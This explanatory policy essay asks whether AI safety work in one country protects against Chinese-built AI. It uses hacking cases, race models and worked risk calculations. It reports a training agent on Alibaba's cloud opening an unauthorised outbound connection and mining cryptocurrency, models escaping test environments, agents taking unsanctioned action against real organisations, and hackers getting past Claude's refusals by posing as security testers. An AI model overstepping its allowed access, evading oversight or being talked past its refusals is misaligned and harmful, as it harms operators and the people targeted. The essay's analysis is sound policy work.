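# Chinese AI and whether safety in one country protects against AI built in another

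## How AI built in one country can harm people in another

A government can tell artificial intelligence companies on its own territory how to train, test and release their systems. It has little say over systems built elsewhere, and those systems, or their effects, cross borders easily. If one country makes its own AI safe, how much safer are its people, or anyone else, when other countries may not do the same? Most people who argue about this question of national strategy have China in mind, because the closest competitors to the leading American companies are Chinese, and China's ruling party has wide powers over the country's companies.

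NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports a finding by TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, that a hacking group known as Huapi used a Chinese AI model to attack a Taiwanese company's email system. The researchers think the model probably came from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models. A Taiwanese AI law, however strict, would have applied to Taiwanese developers, and by this account none of them had any part in the attack. A better-secured email system might have stopped it.

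Home safety means the measures a country takes to prevent AI built or run on its own territory from causing serious harm, such as a strict law for its developers. Defence means the measures that let a country withstand harm from AI it does not oversee, such as better-secured email systems. The standard example of defence is faster software patching. A country can be good at one and poor at the other.

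A safety measure counts as home safety if it applies to AI in the home country, even when it protects people abroad, as it often does. TeamT5 also found a Chinese hacking group it calls Slime22 using Claude Code, a programming agent made by the American company Anthropic, to help it move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems. Anthropic blocks its services from Chinese-controlled companies and trains its models to refuse such work. The hackers got past the refusals by posing as an engineer running a security test. American home safety was therefore part of the Taiwanese company's protection, though it failed in this case.

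Safety in one country is more limited than the term may suggest. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on. Most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law.

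### Models, weights and testers

This section is about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can write, program, analyse and do many other tasks. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. Developers release models in two main ways. Some keep the model on their own servers and let customers send it requests, so they can monitor customers' use and cut them off. Others publish the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with the hardware can run and alter these open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall them.

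Safeguards are the training and filters meant to make a model refuse or fail at harmful tasks. A company that runs a model on its own servers combines them with monitoring. If the model's weights are released, the safeguards come with them, but anyone who has the weights can try to remove them. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, notes in *Red Lines* (2026) that further training can strip even strong safeguards at very little cost.

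Abilities also cross borders through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes how a smaller "student" model learns from answers or worked solutions produced by a strong "teacher" model. Some of what American companies build therefore turns up later in Chinese systems, whatever American law requires of the original models.

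Two government bodies test these models: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards institute, and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In July 2026 they jointly examined Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Neither body can order Moonshot to change anything. Testing a foreign model is closer to defence than to domestic safety work, because it helps the two bodies tell their own countries what to prepare for.

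### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop or reverse. It can happen without anyone intending harm. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a Chinese project, describes a mild forerunner that occurred while a team was training an agent on Alibaba's cloud service. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by using software tools. The cloud firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder, but concluded from the logs that the agent was responsible. It had opened a connection from inside the protected network to an outside address, which could let traffic back in past the filters, and had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

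The developers caught this incident and wrote it up, so it does not meet the definition. They describe the damage as wasted computing power, higher costs and legal exposure, all of which fell on them. But the agent had made an unauthorised connection to an outside address, and such an address can be in any country.

American and British testers have had similar trouble. NDTV's report mentions a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke out of testing environments, and UK AISI has disclosed that agents in one of its own routine cyber tests took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". A country with frontier developers can therefore be a source of the harm too. Domestic safety work addresses that source directly, because the developer controls the training servers, reads the logs and can switch the machines off. But Bengio and colleagues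 report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testing before release can miss a dangerous ability.

Making a country's own AI safe does very little to protect it from an agent that escapes from servers in another country. The country can still defend itself by closing the security holes the agent would use, detecting it early, and denying it computers to run on. People disagree about whether these defences would be enough against a system much more capable than today's.

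### Misuse

Misuse means that people use an AI system to cause harm. The model does what its user asks, and the user is the problem.

In the summer of 2026, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a hacker's whole set-up because his AI agent had misconfigured a file server and exposed it. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026), the hacker sent instructions over Telegram to an agent running on a DeepSeek model. The agent then searched for exposed machines, downloaded attack code that others had published, and tried it without further help. In one session it found 84 servers running a program with a known flaw, but only one that looked vulnerable, and the attack on that server failed because a setting it needed was switched off. The agent then moved on to another program,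 n8n, which had more than 647,000 exposed servers worldwide, and picked flaws that newer versions had already fixed. None of the autonomous attacks succeeded. The hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand, and three of those attacks worked.

Much of the protection in this case came from simple defences: a setting left off and a login requirement. The software's makers had also fixed the n8n flaws, which protected everyone who had installed the newer version. It would be rash to expect the same result against a better model. Unit 42 regards the workflow as a complete autonomous attack capability despite its failures.

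American safeguards played a smaller part. The traces show that the operator had set up several Chinese models and had only briefly tried Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which Unit 42 interprets as shopping around. Charles Li, chief analyst at TeamT5, says that Chinese hackers want Western models but find their safeguards much harder to get past, so they favour DeepSeek, with its "very low cyber guardrails". Strict safeguards in one country seem to push such people to a laxer supplier instead of stopping them. That still has some value while the laxer supplier's model is weaker, depending on how much weaker it is and how long it stays that way.

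The supplier's own country also has reason to care, because its people can be among the targets. The operator works from Zhuhai, in southern China, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, his targets were in three countries, including Malaysia and China itself. There are already some signs of safety work in China. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to the model that CAISI and UK AISI tested, before publishing its weights. If the removal works, it protects people in every country where someone might have used the model for hacking, without any action by their own governments.

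### State use

State use means a government uses AI that works as intended, for war, espionage, censorship or repression. Remler reports that purchasing records from China's military, the People's Liberation Army, show growing use of models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and that some units are starting to use them for intelligence work. Beihang University, a research partner of the military, has filed patents that use DeepSeek to improve how drone swarms make decisions. The United States also uses AI in war. During its 2026 campaign in Iran, according to reports Remler cites, Anthropic's Claude models helped with targeting for strikes on more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours.

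Safety work in the target country does not control any of this. Better safety work in the country that builds the model would not help the target much either, since a reliable model is more useful to an army than an erratic one. The survey by Bengio and colleagues sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with no separate chapter on military use. A reader who understands AI safety in those terms may therefore miss the main worries of many people in Washington. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* lists surveillance, cyber operations and military decision-making as the fears of officials and lawmakers there.

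Domestic safety measures can only help here by stopping foreign states from using the country's own models, and they do this imperfectly. Anthropic said that Chinese state-backed hackers used Claude Code in September 2025 against 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Otherwise, a country has to rely on defence and the threat of a response. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish, which would weaken that threat.

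Misuse and state use can look identical to the victim. TeamT5 describes the hackers in its logs as affiliated with the Chinese government, so the attack on the Taiwanese email system probably counts as state use, while the man in Zhuhai looks like a private opportunist. The difference affects which remedies might work. Beijing could in principle be persuaded to go after the private hacker, or to press DeepSeek to tighten its safeguards against people like him, but it has no such reason to stop hackers working for the state.

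### Chinese-built and Chinese-overseen

"Chinese AI" can mean Chinese-built systems, which are made by Chinese firms, or Chinese-overseen systems, which operate under the direction of the Chinese party-state.

According to TechInformed, Moonshot published the weights of its Chinese-built model Kimi K3 under its own licence, so other companies can run it on their own machines. A firm in Brazil could therefore use a Chinese-built system that nobody in China directs. A hacking group directed by Beijing could likewise use an American model such as ChatGPT. NDTV reports that a company of about ten people, which develops and sells hacking tools, consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. The company had at least four hacking groups as customers, and the activity of one overlaps with operations attributed to Mustang Panda, a group that the US Justice Department says the Chinese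 government backs.

Remler thinks the gap between the two is narrower than it looks. A 2017 law requires every Chinese organisation and citizen to assist the state's intelligence work. Rules for generative AI give the authorities access to training data and model parameters, and developers must pass a security assessment before they offer a product to the public. He concludes that no Chinese company could refuse a request from the party, though he acknowledges that practical obstacles slow the military's adoption of commercial AI. This establishes that the party can direct companies, but not that it directs what DeepSeek or Moonshot does from day to day.

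He also denies that running a Chinese model on one's own machines removes the risk. Doing so stops data from flowing to China and prevents anyone there from tampering with the answers. But the model keeps any political slant from its training and remains vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. These risks come from the model itself, whereas espionage on Beijing's orders requires Chinese oversight and could happen with a model built elsewhere.

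80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that Chinese companies rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore, and that ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway. Home safety covers AI run on a country's territory as well as AI built there, so these host countries have a say over some Chinese systems in a way the United States does not.

Remler's assessment picks out seven leading Chinese developers:

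- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, which makes the Qwen models
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok
- DeepSeek, which a hedge fund owns and runs as a research laboratory
- MiniMax, a start-up now listed in Hong Kong
- Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi
- Tencent, the messaging and gaming company
- Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, which makes the GLM models

This list will go out of date. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware) now includes the phone maker Xiaomi among the front-runners, and Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sees a changing group of dozens of Chinese labs competing with three American leaders.

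CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, was about level overall with an OpenAI model from the previous December. 80,000 Hours puts the general lag of Chinese models behind American ones at six and a half months, and Tom's Hardware reports that it may be growing to nine. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of around 3 percent, measured in performance rather than time.

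### The positions and what divides them

Some hold that unsafe or hostile AI abroad defeats safety at home, so a country must stay ahead in order to be careful. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a moderate form of this view in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, saying that democracies can slow their development only by as much as their lead over China allows. Qian answers that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. Others hold that safety at home is worth having whatever China does, because a country's own developers can cause a disaster too. A third group sees a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's protection depends on the least careful participant, and concludes that only joint limits will protect anybody. Sihao Huang, a policy fellow at the research organisation RAND, combined parts of these views when he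 told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that the United States should keep a lead, negotiate with China, and also assure it that coming second would not be so bad. Much of the disagreement is about facts: how China has behaved over dangerous biological research and the disclosure of accidents, what its AI developers now do about safety, how much changes once weights are public, and how much time or protection a country gains from a lead, chip controls and defences.

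## How far one country's safety lowers the total risk: a worked calculation

In economics, a public good is something that people can enjoy without paying for it and without leaving less for anyone else, such as a stable climate. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, ask whether AI safety is one too. If it is, countries will tend to supply too little of it, because each pays for its own precautions while foreigners share the benefit. How much a careful country benefits from its own efforts depends on how they combine with those of other countries, which varies with the kind of harm.

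### Weakest link, sum and best shot

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes three ways in which individual contributions can combine into a shared total. In the ordinary case, the total is the sum of all contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, it is the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

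The economist Scott Barrett applied these cases to relations between states in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, and a review by Anomaly (2009) gives some of his examples. One country could protect everyone from an asteroid by building a missile system to divert it. Wiping out polio takes every country, since the disease can spread again from wherever it survives. Slowing climate change lies in between, because it needs most of the large emitters but not small ones such as Monaco.

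Loss of control is closest to a weakest-link problem, since one badly supervised agent in any country is enough to cause it. Misuse is partly a weakest-link problem, because a hacker who can choose among suppliers will pick the laxest model that is good enough. But ordinary cyberattacks also add up, and every supplier that tightens its safeguards may prevent some of them. Software fixes, such as the n8n update in the Zhuhai case, are closer to a best-shot problem, because one maker's work serves users in every country.

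State use fits none of the three. A government that attacks another country wants the harm to happen, so it is not neglecting its share of a common effort.

In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett counts protection against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good, because a pathogen released in any country would threaten all the others. He expects countries in that position to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, such as by stockpiling vaccines. The equivalent for AI would be to shift money from making domestic AI safe to defending against harmful AI.

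Hirshleifer was more hopeful about weakest-link problems, arguing that they reduce the usual tendency to leave the work to others. Someone who neglects one link weakens the whole chain, and a neighbour cannot make up for it. Best-shot problems make the tendency worse because everyone can wait for somebody else to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with volunteers and found the expected pattern. The result is only mildly reassuring about AI, because it depends on people knowing that their own link matters. A government that thinks its developers are already safe enough, or that values speed more than safety, lacks this motive to do its share.

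### If either country can cause the catastrophe

Suppose two countries, home and a rival, each have some chance over the next ten years of causing an AI catastrophe that would hit both. All the numbers in this example and the next are invented to show how the arithmetic works, and are not estimates of any real country's risk.

Call home's chance *a* and the rival's *b*. If the two are independent, the chance that neither country causes a catastrophe is (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), so the total risk is

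1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

With both countries at 10%, the chance of avoiding both risks is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the total risk is 19%. If the home country cuts its own risk to 2% through hard work on safety, the total falls to 11.8%, a reduction of more than a third without any help from the rival. But the home country can't get the total below 10% on its own, because the rival's risk remains even if its own is zero. If the rival also cut its risk to 2%, the total would be about 4%.

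Cutting home's risk by 8 points lowered the total by only 7.2 points, because home safety makes no difference in the cases where the rival causes the catastrophe anyway. Each point cut at home therefore lowers the total by 1 − *b* points. If the rival's risk were 50%, the same 8-point cut would lower the total from 55% to 51%. Home safety reduces the total less when the rival is more reckless, but it still helps unless the rival is certain to cause a catastrophe.

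Adding countries has a similar effect. If five countries each have a 10% risk, the total is 41%. If one of them cuts its risk to 2%, the total falls only to 36%. If all five do, it falls to just under 10%.

One country's safety helps more here than it would under a strict weakest-link rule, where both countries are only as protected as the less careful one and the home country gains nothing by being more careful than its rival. That rule would be correct if the two countries' failures overlapped completely, so that anything that defeated the home country's precautions also defeated the rival's. The total risk would then stay at 10% even after the home country cut its own risk. Some overlap is likely because developers copy so much from one another's models and methods, and the more overlap there is, the less one country can achieve alone.

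The calculation so far assumes that the rival does not react. If the rival copies some of home's safety methods and its risk falls from 10% to 7%, the total falls to 8.9%, which is lower than home could make it alone. This is the best-shot case again, because one country does the research and others use it, as the world used polio vaccines developed in the United States. But Blomquist and colleagues point out that work on safety can also advance capabilities, so a country that shares its methods may be helping a competitor catch up.

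The rival might instead take advantage of home's caution by cutting corners on safety. In this example, home's gain would disappear completely only if the rival's risk, *b*, rose by almost three quarters to about 17.3%, which would bring the total back to 19%. Barrett describes a similar effect with pollution. When one group of countries cuts its emissions, its industries' costs go up, production shifts to other countries, and emissions there increase. On a small scale, the same thing happens in AI when hackers turn to DeepSeek because Western safeguards are harder to get past.

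### If the first country decides the outcome

The sum looks different to people who expect AI to give a decisive capability to whoever gets there first, meaning a lead so large that the winner determines what happens to everybody else. On that assumption the loser's carelessness never takes effect. What counts is who wins and how careful the winner is. If *w* is home's chance of being first, the total risk is

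*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*.

Suppose the home country has an 80% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, while the rival has a 30% chance of causing one if it wins. The total risk is 14%. If the home country cuts its own risk to 2% without slowing down, the total falls to 7.6%.

Safety work may slow home down, however. In this example, with home's risk at 2%, the total climbs back to 14% if *w* falls to about 57%, a loss of 23 points in home's chance of being first. If *w* falls further, home's safety work has made the world less safe.

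That margin depends heavily on the rival's risk. If the rival's risk were only 10%, the same as home's at the start, home's safety work could never raise the total risk, however much it slowed home down. If the rival's risk were 60%, the safety work would lower the total risk as long as home's chance of winning, which starts at 80%, stayed above 69%. Even if a win for the rival meant certain catastrophe, home's chance of winning could fall to about 73% before the safety work did any net harm.

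*Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes the racing view, which it defines as the view that a country should avoid anything that slows its own frontier development and should try to slow its competitors. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) Both are ways of raising *w* in the formula. But with the numbers above, a country that only raced could not get the total risk below 10%, even if it were certain to win, because its own AI would still carry a 10% risk. If it instead cut that risk to 2% and kept an 80% chance of winning, the total would be 7.6%.

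The value of *b* depends on which outcomes it includes. Someone who mainly fears state use will count both accidents and the chance that the rival's AI works perfectly and its government uses it to dominate other countries. This can push *b* far above what the rival's safety record would suggest, so two people who agree about how careful Chinese developers are can still put very different numbers into the formula.

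### A race in which safety costs speed

In the example, home's risk and its chance of winning were separate numbers. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, links the two. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster.

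A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards the others. A team with enmity 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own.

The other important quantity is µ. If µ is large, skill mostly decides the race and there is little to gain from skimping on safety. If it is close to zero, skimping is almost the only way to win, and in equilibrium nobody takes any precautions. With µ set at 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

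| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The first column shows most simply why extra teams are dangerous. A team that lowers its safety level slightly becomes a little more likely to win, and the lower safety does harm only if the team wins, since only the winner's AI can fail. Each team wins half the time when there are two teams but only one time in five when there are five, so with five teams the expected harm from a team's own carelessness is much smaller and it has more reason to lower its safety. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can instead reduce the danger if µ is large enough. In that case only weak teams lower their safety, and a weak team is less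 likely to win when there are more teams.

The United States and China each have several frontier developers, which compete with one another as well as with those abroad. A safety law binding every developer in one country would stop them from cutting safety to get ahead of each other, even if it did nothing about foreign developers. The model does not include such a law, but the risk it calculates is usually lower with fewer independent competitors, and the authors recommend encouraging teams to merge.

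The model's most surprising result is that it is always safest if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. When all capabilities are public, the leader can work out the highest safety level that gives the second team no reason to overtake it, which is its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to drop its own safety to 0.3, and winning that way would be worth 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same, a 60% chance of an outcome the second team values at 0.5, so it has no reason to try. If enmity were 1, the same lead would support a safety level of only 0.3.

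Dario Amodei makes a very similar claim, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. In the model, how much caution a given lead allows also depends on how bad each side thinks losing would be. The United States could therefore make itself freer to be cautious by lowering the stakes as well as by extending its lead. Assuring China that second place would not be so bad, as Sihao Huang suggests, is one way to lower them.

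### What the race model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues call their model simple, and some of its simplifications matter here. In it, every precaution slows a team down, and by the same amount for every team. All teams feel the same enmity towards each other. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model values a disaster at zero for every team, so it hurts them all equally. Nobody can defend against a disaster, and a losing team's AI can do no damage. The model therefore covers the case where the country that finishes first decides the outcome, but is of little use for the case where either country can cause a catastrophe.

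The result about information is the least secure, because the model assumes that the slightest lead wins the race outright. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) assumes instead that a small lead only improves the chance of winning. States that learn about each other's capabilities may then find that they are far apart and ease off the race, or that they are close and cut safety to win. The paper finds that, on balance, public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless small leads are highly decisive. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) concludes that if the country that is behind is not very capable, or the two sides are only moderately hostile, that country does not use the risky technology unless it catches up.

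The teams also choose once and cannot respond to what the others do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and decide when to stop for good. If each sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops knows that its rival will notice and has reason to follow. If they learn of each other's decisions too slowly, one possible outcome is that neither ever stops and disaster is certain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms pause and restart while safety research catches up, and finds that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think both models may apply to the United States and China. Secrecy lowers the risk in the 2013 model but raises it in these two, because a firm has to see its rival's restraint to respond in kind.

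The models also differ on whether a greater danger makes competitors more careful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a high enough risk rules out an all-out race, since a disaster would end both firms' profits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when the winner gains a large enough advantage, the players keep racing no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. Appeals to a common interest in survival may therefore not be enough to stop a race if governments believe the winner takes nearly everything.

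### The quantities in dispute

Whether one country's safety is worth what the country gives up for it depends most on the rival's risk. One country acting alone can't bring the total risk below the rival's, and in a race the rival's risk also determines how much losing the lead matters. China's biosafety record and its AI developers' current practices are evidence about the accident part of this risk, but much weaker evidence about what its government would do with AI that worked.

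Safety work can also shorten a country's lead. Chinese models are perhaps six to nine months behind American ones, so a precaution that takes two weeks would hardly change who comes first, but one that takes a year might. Estimates of the actual delay vary, and some safety work may cause none.

The rival's reaction is the hardest quantity to observe. In the first example, the home country's safety effort brought the total risk to 11.8% if the rival did not react, 8.9% if it copied some of the methods, and 19% or more if it took enough extra risks in response. People who argue about the home country's safety often assume one of these reactions without saying so.

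## The view that unsafe or hostile AI abroad defeats safety at home

A careful country acting alone cannot bring the total risk below the risk its rival creates. People who think that foreign AI defeats safety at home therefore mostly argue that China's share of the risk is high. Some expect Chinese developers to cause a disaster by accident, while others expect the Chinese state to do harm on purpose with AI that works as intended.

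### The accident argument

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley set out the fear of accidents in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), written when both worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They begin with Chernobyl, the worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War, which happened at an obscure Ukrainian power station while the superpowers worried about nuclear war. A flawed design and operators' mistakes caused it, and "authoritarian crisis bungling" made it worse. They think AI could follow the same pattern, with an engineer's error causing the damage while everyone watches the arms race. In their view, this would not require a superintelligent machine. One of their examples is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms briefly wiped a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes.

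They think such an accident is most likely in China, mainly because of what they call "disaster amnesia". Censors hide accidents and officials falsify death tolls, so the public cannot demand changes and the government is under little pressure to learn. Legislators in Ohio started work on new safety rules after a train carrying chemicals derailed there in February 2023. The Chinese authorities also announced reforms after two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, but they buried the wreckage.

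People who seldom hear about technology failing tend to trust it. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley told Joe Webster of the Atlantic Council that the danger lies in the causes of this optimism rather than the optimism itself. One cause she named was a loose safety culture in which technological promise nearly always outweighs risk. She also said that whistleblowers in China have essentially no protection and rarely get the public's attention. An engineer who noticed something alarming would therefore have good reason to keep quiet.

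Drexel and Kelley argue that rivalry makes this worse because a challenger usually accepts more risk than the incumbent it wants to overtake. They cite China's rush into commercial satellite launches in the 1990s, which ended with a rocket hitting a Chinese town in 1996 and killing an unknown number of people. They also argue that after an accident, officials who fear for their careers hide it from their superiors, which gives a small accident time to grow. Their evidence includes the SARS and COVID-19 outbreaks.

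Drexel and Kelley anticipate the objections that China has been fairly willing to regulate AI and that its models trail American ones. They reply that many of the rules aim only to keep companies obedient and competitive, or to suppress information that threatens the regime. They add that a trailing developer can steal or copy a more advanced model and strip out its safety features.

They want the United States to watch Chinese AI laboratories for signs of danger and plan for accidents that spread beyond China's borders, as it has done with Chinese biological laboratories, nuclear reactors and space operations. They also want it to limit China's access to the most dangerous capabilities. Drexel told Webster that chip restrictions were a step in that direction, though not foolproof. Finally, they call for international safety norms. Drexel did not expect China to follow such norms without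 solid verification, while Kelley thought that even a norm China ignored would give others a standard to judge it by.

### How well the 2023 judgement has lasted

Drexel and Kelley described China as it was in spring 2023, about twenty months before DeepSeek released R1, which Chinese state companies, surveillance firms and the army then adopted. They acknowledged that China's drive to lead in AI had not yet produced a crisis. In the interview, Drexel knew of some Chinese writers on AI safety but thought them peripheral. That view is now out of date, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington research institute, described a significant shift over the previous two years in how people in Chinese AI viewed and discussed safety. More discussion does not prove that developers have become more careful, but it makes it hard to believe that Chinese society has forgotten how technology can fail.

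Their evidence is also indirect. A survey of the public is weak evidence of how engineers at DeepSeek test a model, and the examples of trains and rockets involve other technologies. A more direct comparison would count AI accidents in each country. Many of the known cases of agents breaking out of test environments involve American models, which might mean that American developers have more accidents or that they admit to more of them. Drexel and Kelley's theory predicts that they admit to more. However, the agent that mined cryptocurrency on Alibaba's cloud is publicly known because its Chinese developers published the story. This is weak evidence against the theory, since the developers bore the costs themselves and no official had anything to hide.

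Drexel has since made a broader argument. He wrote CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report on the two countries' AI competition. In announcing it, CNAS (2025) listed catastrophic risks as one of four areas at stake, alongside norms of conflict, state power and bioethics. Drexel is now at the Hudson Institute, and his *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026) describes a moral contest over AI's future ethical character that underlies the military and economic one. His concern here is closer to who controls AI than to the risk of losing control of it.

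### The argument from state use

Remler leaves uncontrolled AI mostly to other researchers. His June 2026 report is about harms that follow from Communist Party rule, which reach the United States in two ways, or "vectors". The party-state can use AI itself, or Chinese AI can spread abroad and serve the party's interests without anyone in Beijing doing anything further. Remler combines these with three "domains" of harm to get six kinds of risk:

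| Domain | The party-state uses AI | Chinese AI spreads abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic (physical force) | A stronger military, including its cyber operations | Hostile states and armed groups get capable models with weak safeguards |
| Cognitive (what people believe) | Surveillance, censorship and influence campaigns | Openings for espionage, and answers that favour the party's views |
| Economic-technological | Dominance in strategic industries | Foreign dependence that Beijing can exploit |

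GoLaxy, a Beijing company, is a good example of cognitive harm by the state. Leaked documents show it using a DeepSeek-powered system to build psychological profiles, generate fake personas and run influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. It worked with Chinese military and intelligence clients, including the army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan.

On the spread of Chinese AI, Remler cites a 2021 rule that requires Chinese organisations to report security flaws to the government before disclosing them publicly. If a DeepSeek model has a weakness, Chinese intelligence may therefore learn of it before the foreign companies that run the model do. He also expects dependence on Chinese models to grow. A start-up can switch models with modest effort, but a ministry that has tuned a model on national data, trained its staff and rebuilt its procedures around it will find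 switching much harder.

Jordan Schneider, who runs the ChinaTalk newsletter, doubts that last point. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute*, he argues that users who have downloaded a model can alter or replace it, so China has little hold over them. Remler's argument seems stronger for large bureaucracies and Schneider's for everyone else. Neither cites a case of Beijing using such dependence to get its way.

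The evidence also varies by military use. Remler thinks today's models are good enough for selective use in intelligence analysis and planning. They are not yet much use in weapons, which have limited onboard computing power and must work through jamming and damaged sensors. He regards these as engineering and bureaucratic problems that the army can eventually solve.

### Measuring what the systems can do

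Remler thinks officials in Washington should ask whether Chinese AI systems have crossed particular thresholds, such as being able to carry out a whole cyberattack without human help. They usually ask how far behind China is, which he thinks is the wrong measure because it makes them complacent when the gap grows and defeatist when it shrinks. A Chinese model that could carry out such an attack would threaten Americans however good American models were. Better American models would not reduce surveillance in China either.

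In early 2026 he judged that Chinese models could help with individual stages of an attack and might carry out whole attacks later that year. That summer Unit 42 found that the Zhuhai hacker's DeepSeek agent had chosen targets and tried exploits by itself, though its attacks failed.

The measure works less well where the two sides' systems interact. The danger from a Chinese hacking model depends partly on American models, because it will find fewer vulnerabilities if a better model has already helped defenders fix them. Remler allows for some of this when he says that a wider gap would reduce some risks without eliminating any.

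His six recommendations are mostly about finding out more:

- The Commerce Department should publish a risk assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency should issue warnings about Chinese models and set up a centre where American developers share information about AI-enabled attacks.
- Commerce should write security-testing guidelines for American companies that host Chinese models.
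- The Energy Department should test Chinese models in secret at the national laboratories, on tasks such as military planning and biological weapons design.
- The State Department should meet monthly with nine close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, to share findings and agree on joint action.
- Commerce should report twice a year on the state of China's AI industry.

Remler considers these measures the groundwork for harsher ones, such as tighter export controls and limits on investment. He thinks the government needs better information to target those well. He complained that UK AISI had never mentioned a Chinese model in its publications. Within weeks, UK AISI and CAISI had jointly tested Kimi K3.

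His summary lists the search company Baidu among the seven leading Chinese developers he wants the government to watch, but his main text lists ByteDance instead. The main text is probably right, because there he identifies the seven by comparing their systems and then discusses ByteDance's models.

### Why a controlled system is not a safe one

Alignment research tries to make an AI system do what its developers or operators intend. It is the main technical response to the fear of losing control of AI, so it might help with the accidents that Drexel and Kelley describe. It does not answer Remler's argument, because a system under a hostile state's control is still unsafe for the people that state wants to harm. If GoLaxy's system did exactly what its operators wanted, it would be well aligned in this sense, and people in Taiwan would be worse off than if it kept failing.

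Some researchers use "alignment" in a more ambitious sense, to mean that a system would refuse to do serious harm no matter who gave the order. A foreign population would benefit a lot if a rival's AI were aligned in this sense. But a government that can train its own models, or retrain published ones, can decide what those models refuse to do.

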